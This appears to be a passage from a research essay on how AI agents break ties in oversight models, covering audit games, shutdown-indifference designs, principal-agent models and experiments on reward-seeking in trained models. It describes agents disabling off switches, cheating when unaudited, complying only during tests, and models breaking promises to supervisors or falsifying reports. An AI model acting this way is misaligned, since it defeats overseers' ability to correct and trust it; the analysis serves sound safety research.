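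Testing is more informative about the trained policy than about an agent with a further goal. If the policy doesn't cheat on any of 300 independent tied tasks, the overseer can be about 95 percent confident that it cheats on less than 1 percent of such tasks. An agent with a further goal may not face a tie during the test. If cheating in a test would lead the developer to retrain the agent, and retraining would damage the goal, the agent has a reason to comply that disappears after deployment.

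An overseer might try to change the further goal instead of offering a stronger incentive. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving an AI system what it wants where that takes few resources, so that its unintended motives weigh less against its aligned ones. Once those preferences are satisfied, the system has less reason to use them to break ties.

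Training could also instil a goal that favours the overseer. In *Training for Alignment*, Gao and Wolitzky (2026) model a principal that prescribes an agent's actions in some situations, which shifts the bias that guides the agent in all the others. The best training over-corrects, prescribing more than the principal would want for its own sake, because this moves the bias further. But if the principal evaluates training more pessimistically, under-correcting or not training at all may be better. Flexible preferences benefit the principal if it knows which biases are possible and full alignment is among them, but they can otherwise do harm.

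### Shutdown designs that aim at a tie

Some designs create indifference on purpose. An agent that receives no reward after a shutdown has a reason to disable its off switch. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) examines a proposal called utility indifference, which compensates the agent for exactly the utility it would lose by being shut down.

Let $U_N$ be the agent's payoff in normal operation and $U_S$ its payoff for shutting down as instructed. In a simple version, the agent receives $U_N$ if nobody presses the shutdown button and $U_S+\theta$ if someone does, where

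$$\theta=E[U_N\mid\text{no press}]-E[U_S\mid\text{press}].$$

If the probability of a press is $P$, the agent's expected payoff is

$$(1-P)\,E[U_N\mid\text{no press}]+P\,\bigl(E[U_S\mid\text{press}]+\theta\bigr)=E[U_N\mid\text{no press}].$$

The weights $P$ and $1-P$ have dropped out, so the agent gains nothing by making a press more or less likely in itself.

Suppose normal operation is worth 1 and shutdown is worth 0, so that $\theta=1$. The agent then expects 1 whether it leaves the button alone, disables it or presses it. If the button's circuit uses computing time worth 0.001 to the agent, disabling the button raises the agent's expected value to 1.001 and breaks the tie. The agent then disables the overseer's off switch to gain 0.001, even if the overseer would have used the switch half the time.

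In the audit game, the overseer could break the tie by auditing slightly more, but slightly increasing the compensation does not help here. If the overseer adds a bonus $b$ to $\theta$, the agent's expected payoff is $1+Pb$. The agent then does best by pressing the button itself if the bonus is positive, and by disabling it if the bonus is negative. Leaving the button to the overseer always gives a payoff between those of the other two options, so it can be tied for best but never strictly best, like the middle target in the patrol with three targets on one route.

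The overseer needs another instrument, such as a penalty for tampering with the button in either direction. If inspections catch one act of tampering in a hundred and the penalty is 1, the expected penalty is 0.01. This is more than the 0.001 the agent could save by tampering, so it prefers to leave the button alone. But the penalty requires monitoring, which the compensation was supposed to make less important.

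Soares and colleagues noticed a related defect. The agent has no incentive to keep the button working or to build the same shutdown behaviour into new systems it creates. Its expected payoff depends only on what happens in normal operation, so it would accept any failure in a shutdown for the smallest gain in normal operation. They concluded that none of the proposals they considered met all their requirements.

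*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) gives a robot a positive reason to accept a shutdown. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. Its payoff is the same as the person's, but it doesn't know the value $U$ of the action. Switching off is worth 0. If the person always decides correctly, waiting is worth $E[\max(U,0)]$, which is at least as much as acting at once or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative.

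For example, suppose the action is worth −1 with probability $q$ and 1 otherwise, with $q$ at most one half. Acting at once is worth $1-2q$ and waiting is worth $1-q$, so the robot prefers to wait by a margin of $q$, which reflects its own uncertainty. As the robot learns more about what people want, $q$ shrinks, and a robot that is certain the action is good is indifferent between acting and waiting.

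A person who sometimes makes mistakes tips the balance. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability $e$ and waiting costs $k$, the margin for waiting becomes

$$q-e-k.$$

A robot that estimates a 0.5 percent chance that its action is harmful will act at once if it expects the person to be wrong 1 percent of the time. This is the right choice by its own estimate, but that estimate may be wrong, and a robot that is mistakenly certain has no incentive to let anyone correct it. Utility indifference puts the agent at a tie from the start, whereas the off-switch game approaches a tie as the robot becomes more confident.

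### Ties in principal-agent models of AI

Economic models of AI oversight also produce ties, sometimes without a stated rule for breaking them. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) propose treating a supervising AI and the agents it directs as employer and employees. They illustrate the idea with a worker in a gold mine, whose find is worth \$2,000 with probability 2/3 if the worker works hard and 1/3 if the worker shirks. Otherwise it is worth \$500.

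They calculate that a bonus for the larger find must be at least \$100 to induce hard work, and then set it at exactly \$100. The employer's expected profit is about \$1,433 if the worker works hard, as they assume. But by their own condition the worker is indifferent. If it shirks, the profit is about \$967, which is less than the \$1,000 the employer would make by paying no bonus. A bonus of \$101 would remove the tie for an extra 67 cents on average. (Their diagram gives the effort level as 10. If that is its cost in dollars, the threshold is only \$30, and a bonus of \$100 leaves the worker with a comfortable margin.)

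The tie is less harmful in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024). An overseer tests an AI system that may be misaligned and that cannot tell a test from the real task. In deployment, a misaligned system gets −1 for behaving well and $R$ for misbehaving, while the overseer gets $G$ from good behaviour and −1 from bad behaviour. Both get 0 if the system is not deployed. When $R$ is larger than $1/G$, the overseer's best achievable outcome is for a misaligned system to behave well with probability $R/(R+1)$. The system's expected payoff from deployment is then 0, so it is indifferent between being deployed and not.

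With $R=4$ and $G=2$, this system behaves well 80 percent of the time and is worth 1.4 to the overseer. A tied system that preferred to stay out of use could misbehave in the tests and leave the overseer with 0, which means no benefit from deployment but also no damage. The overseer could instead aim for good behaviour 78 percent of the time, which gives the system a margin of 0.1 in favour of deployment and is still worth 1.34 to the overseer. This target is realistic if the overseer can run many tests and commit to a deployment rule, since Chen and colleagues prove that more tests bring the overseer as close as it likes to the 80 percent case.

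### Evidence from trained models

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, for example, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and the developer prefers single ones. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style its grader supposedly prefers, the model is following the grader's preference rather than the developer's.

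The experiment used three matters of coding style with no correct answer, so it is the closest available to a test of ties. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of the AI system sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the documents set users against the developer, the difference in how often the system sided with each changed comparatively little across versions. A belief about the grader was therefore enough to settle choices that would otherwise hardly matter.

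The model's belief about what its grader rewarded also affected whether it chose honesty or success. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then couldn't finish its task without it. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time after documents describing a grader that rewarded task completion, and 9 percent of the time after documents describing one that rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The team's summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports a similar pattern in a test where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports.

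These experiments don't test tie-breaking directly. In every comparison that involved the grader, the documents described it as preferring one option, so a reward-seeking model was not indifferent. In a direct test, the model would learn that the grader scores both options equally while users and the developer both favour one of them. The comparison between users and the developer left the grader out, but it doesn't replace this test because its documents described users and the developer as disagreeing.

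The effect may also be specific to certain training runs. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find it in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

A theory of when reward-seeking spreads would help explain such differences. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In its toy model, reward-seeking can start very rare and still dominate if training is diverse enough.

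This framework is relevant to ties between whole strategies. A model that pursues the intended goal and one that pursues the grader's approval earn the same reward whenever the grader rewards the right thing, so other features of training determine which one develops. The framework explains how traits spread during training, but it does not test what a finished model does when it is indifferent between two actions.

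Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied a related question using more than 100 training sequences and over 250 new environments. They found that salient features of the environment drove the agents' behaviour. When training leaves a choice open, an agent may therefore choose based on whatever stands out, even if it has nothing to do with what the overseer wants.

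Economic games offer some evidence on goodwill. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) compared language models with people in the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money with another. GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models gave away more than people did. This suggests that a model might also help when it loses nothing by doing so, as the optimistic assumption requires. However, the recipient was another player rather than an overseer, and the money had no known connection to anything the models' training had rewarded.

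Dictator games could provide a cleaner test. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) instructed some models to care only about their own payoff. That instruction would leave a model indifferent between 400 for each player and 400 for itself with 750 for the other, so its choice would show how it breaks the tie. Replacing the other player with an overseer would bring the test closer to AI oversight.

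### When the attributed payoffs are wrong

A more basic objection is that an overseer may misjudge an AI system's payoffs by more than any margin it could feasibly add. The bound of $\delta/\Delta$ on the loss from adding a margin is useful only if $\delta$ is at least as large as the error. In the audit game, the overseer assumes that the agent loses 9 if an audit catches it cheating. Suppose cheating is actually worth 1 to the agent whether or not it is caught. The overseer's estimate of the agent's payoff from being caught is then off by 10, the full range of the agent's payoffs. The agent strictly prefers to cheat at every audit rate, so how it breaks ties is irrelevant.

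Training makes such errors plausible because a reward shapes a model's behaviour without necessarily becoming the model's goal. If the overseer assumes that a model with the intended goal and a model that seeks reward have the same payoffs, it will be badly wrong about at least one of them when no grader is present.

One reply is that the payoffs, on Salas's reading, only have to predict behaviour, and the overseer can check whether they do without settling what the agent wants. The overseer could apply audit rates of 5, 10, 20 and 40 percent to similar tasks and record how often the agent cheats. If cheating hardly changes with the rate, the assumed penalty is wrong, and a larger margin won't help.

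Such checks work only if the agent behaves the same way in the test as it does elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that recognized a question about graders as a test and answered accordingly. They instilled beliefs through documents partly to avoid this problem. An overseer that varies its audit rates would have to vary them during ordinary use.

A second reply is that the attributed payoffs may be close to correct for some systems. The late version of o3 behaved much as an incentive model would predict, usually keeping its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Audits and rewards can steer a system like this as long as it expects them. The developers would still prefer a system that was honest whether or not it expected them. The result for Olmo 3 also suggests not every trained model responds so strongly to its grader.

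The overseer can also allow for the possibility that its whole model is wrong. Suppose it believes that with probability $w$ the agent in the audit game will cheat whatever the audit rate, and that otherwise the assumed payoffs are right. At any audit rate $x$ above 10 percent, its expected payoff is

$$-(1-w)\,x+w\,(-10+4x)=-10w+(5w-1)\,x.$$

If $w$ is below 1/5, further audits lower the overseer's payoff, so it should audit only as much as needed to deter an agent with the assumed payoffs. If $w$ is above 1/5, it should audit everything. With $w=0.1$, an audit rate of 11 percent gives a payoff of about −1.06, and auditing everything gives −1.5. With $w=0.3$, the payoffs are about −2.95 and −2.5. In this range of audit rates, the choice depends on how much the overseer trusts its model, not on the tie-breaking rule.

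Limiting the damage the agent can do helps regardless of its payoffs. If restricted permissions halved the harm from cheating, whether or not it was caught, an overseer that audited 11 percent of the work and was completely wrong about the agent would get a payoff of about −4.84 instead of −9.56.
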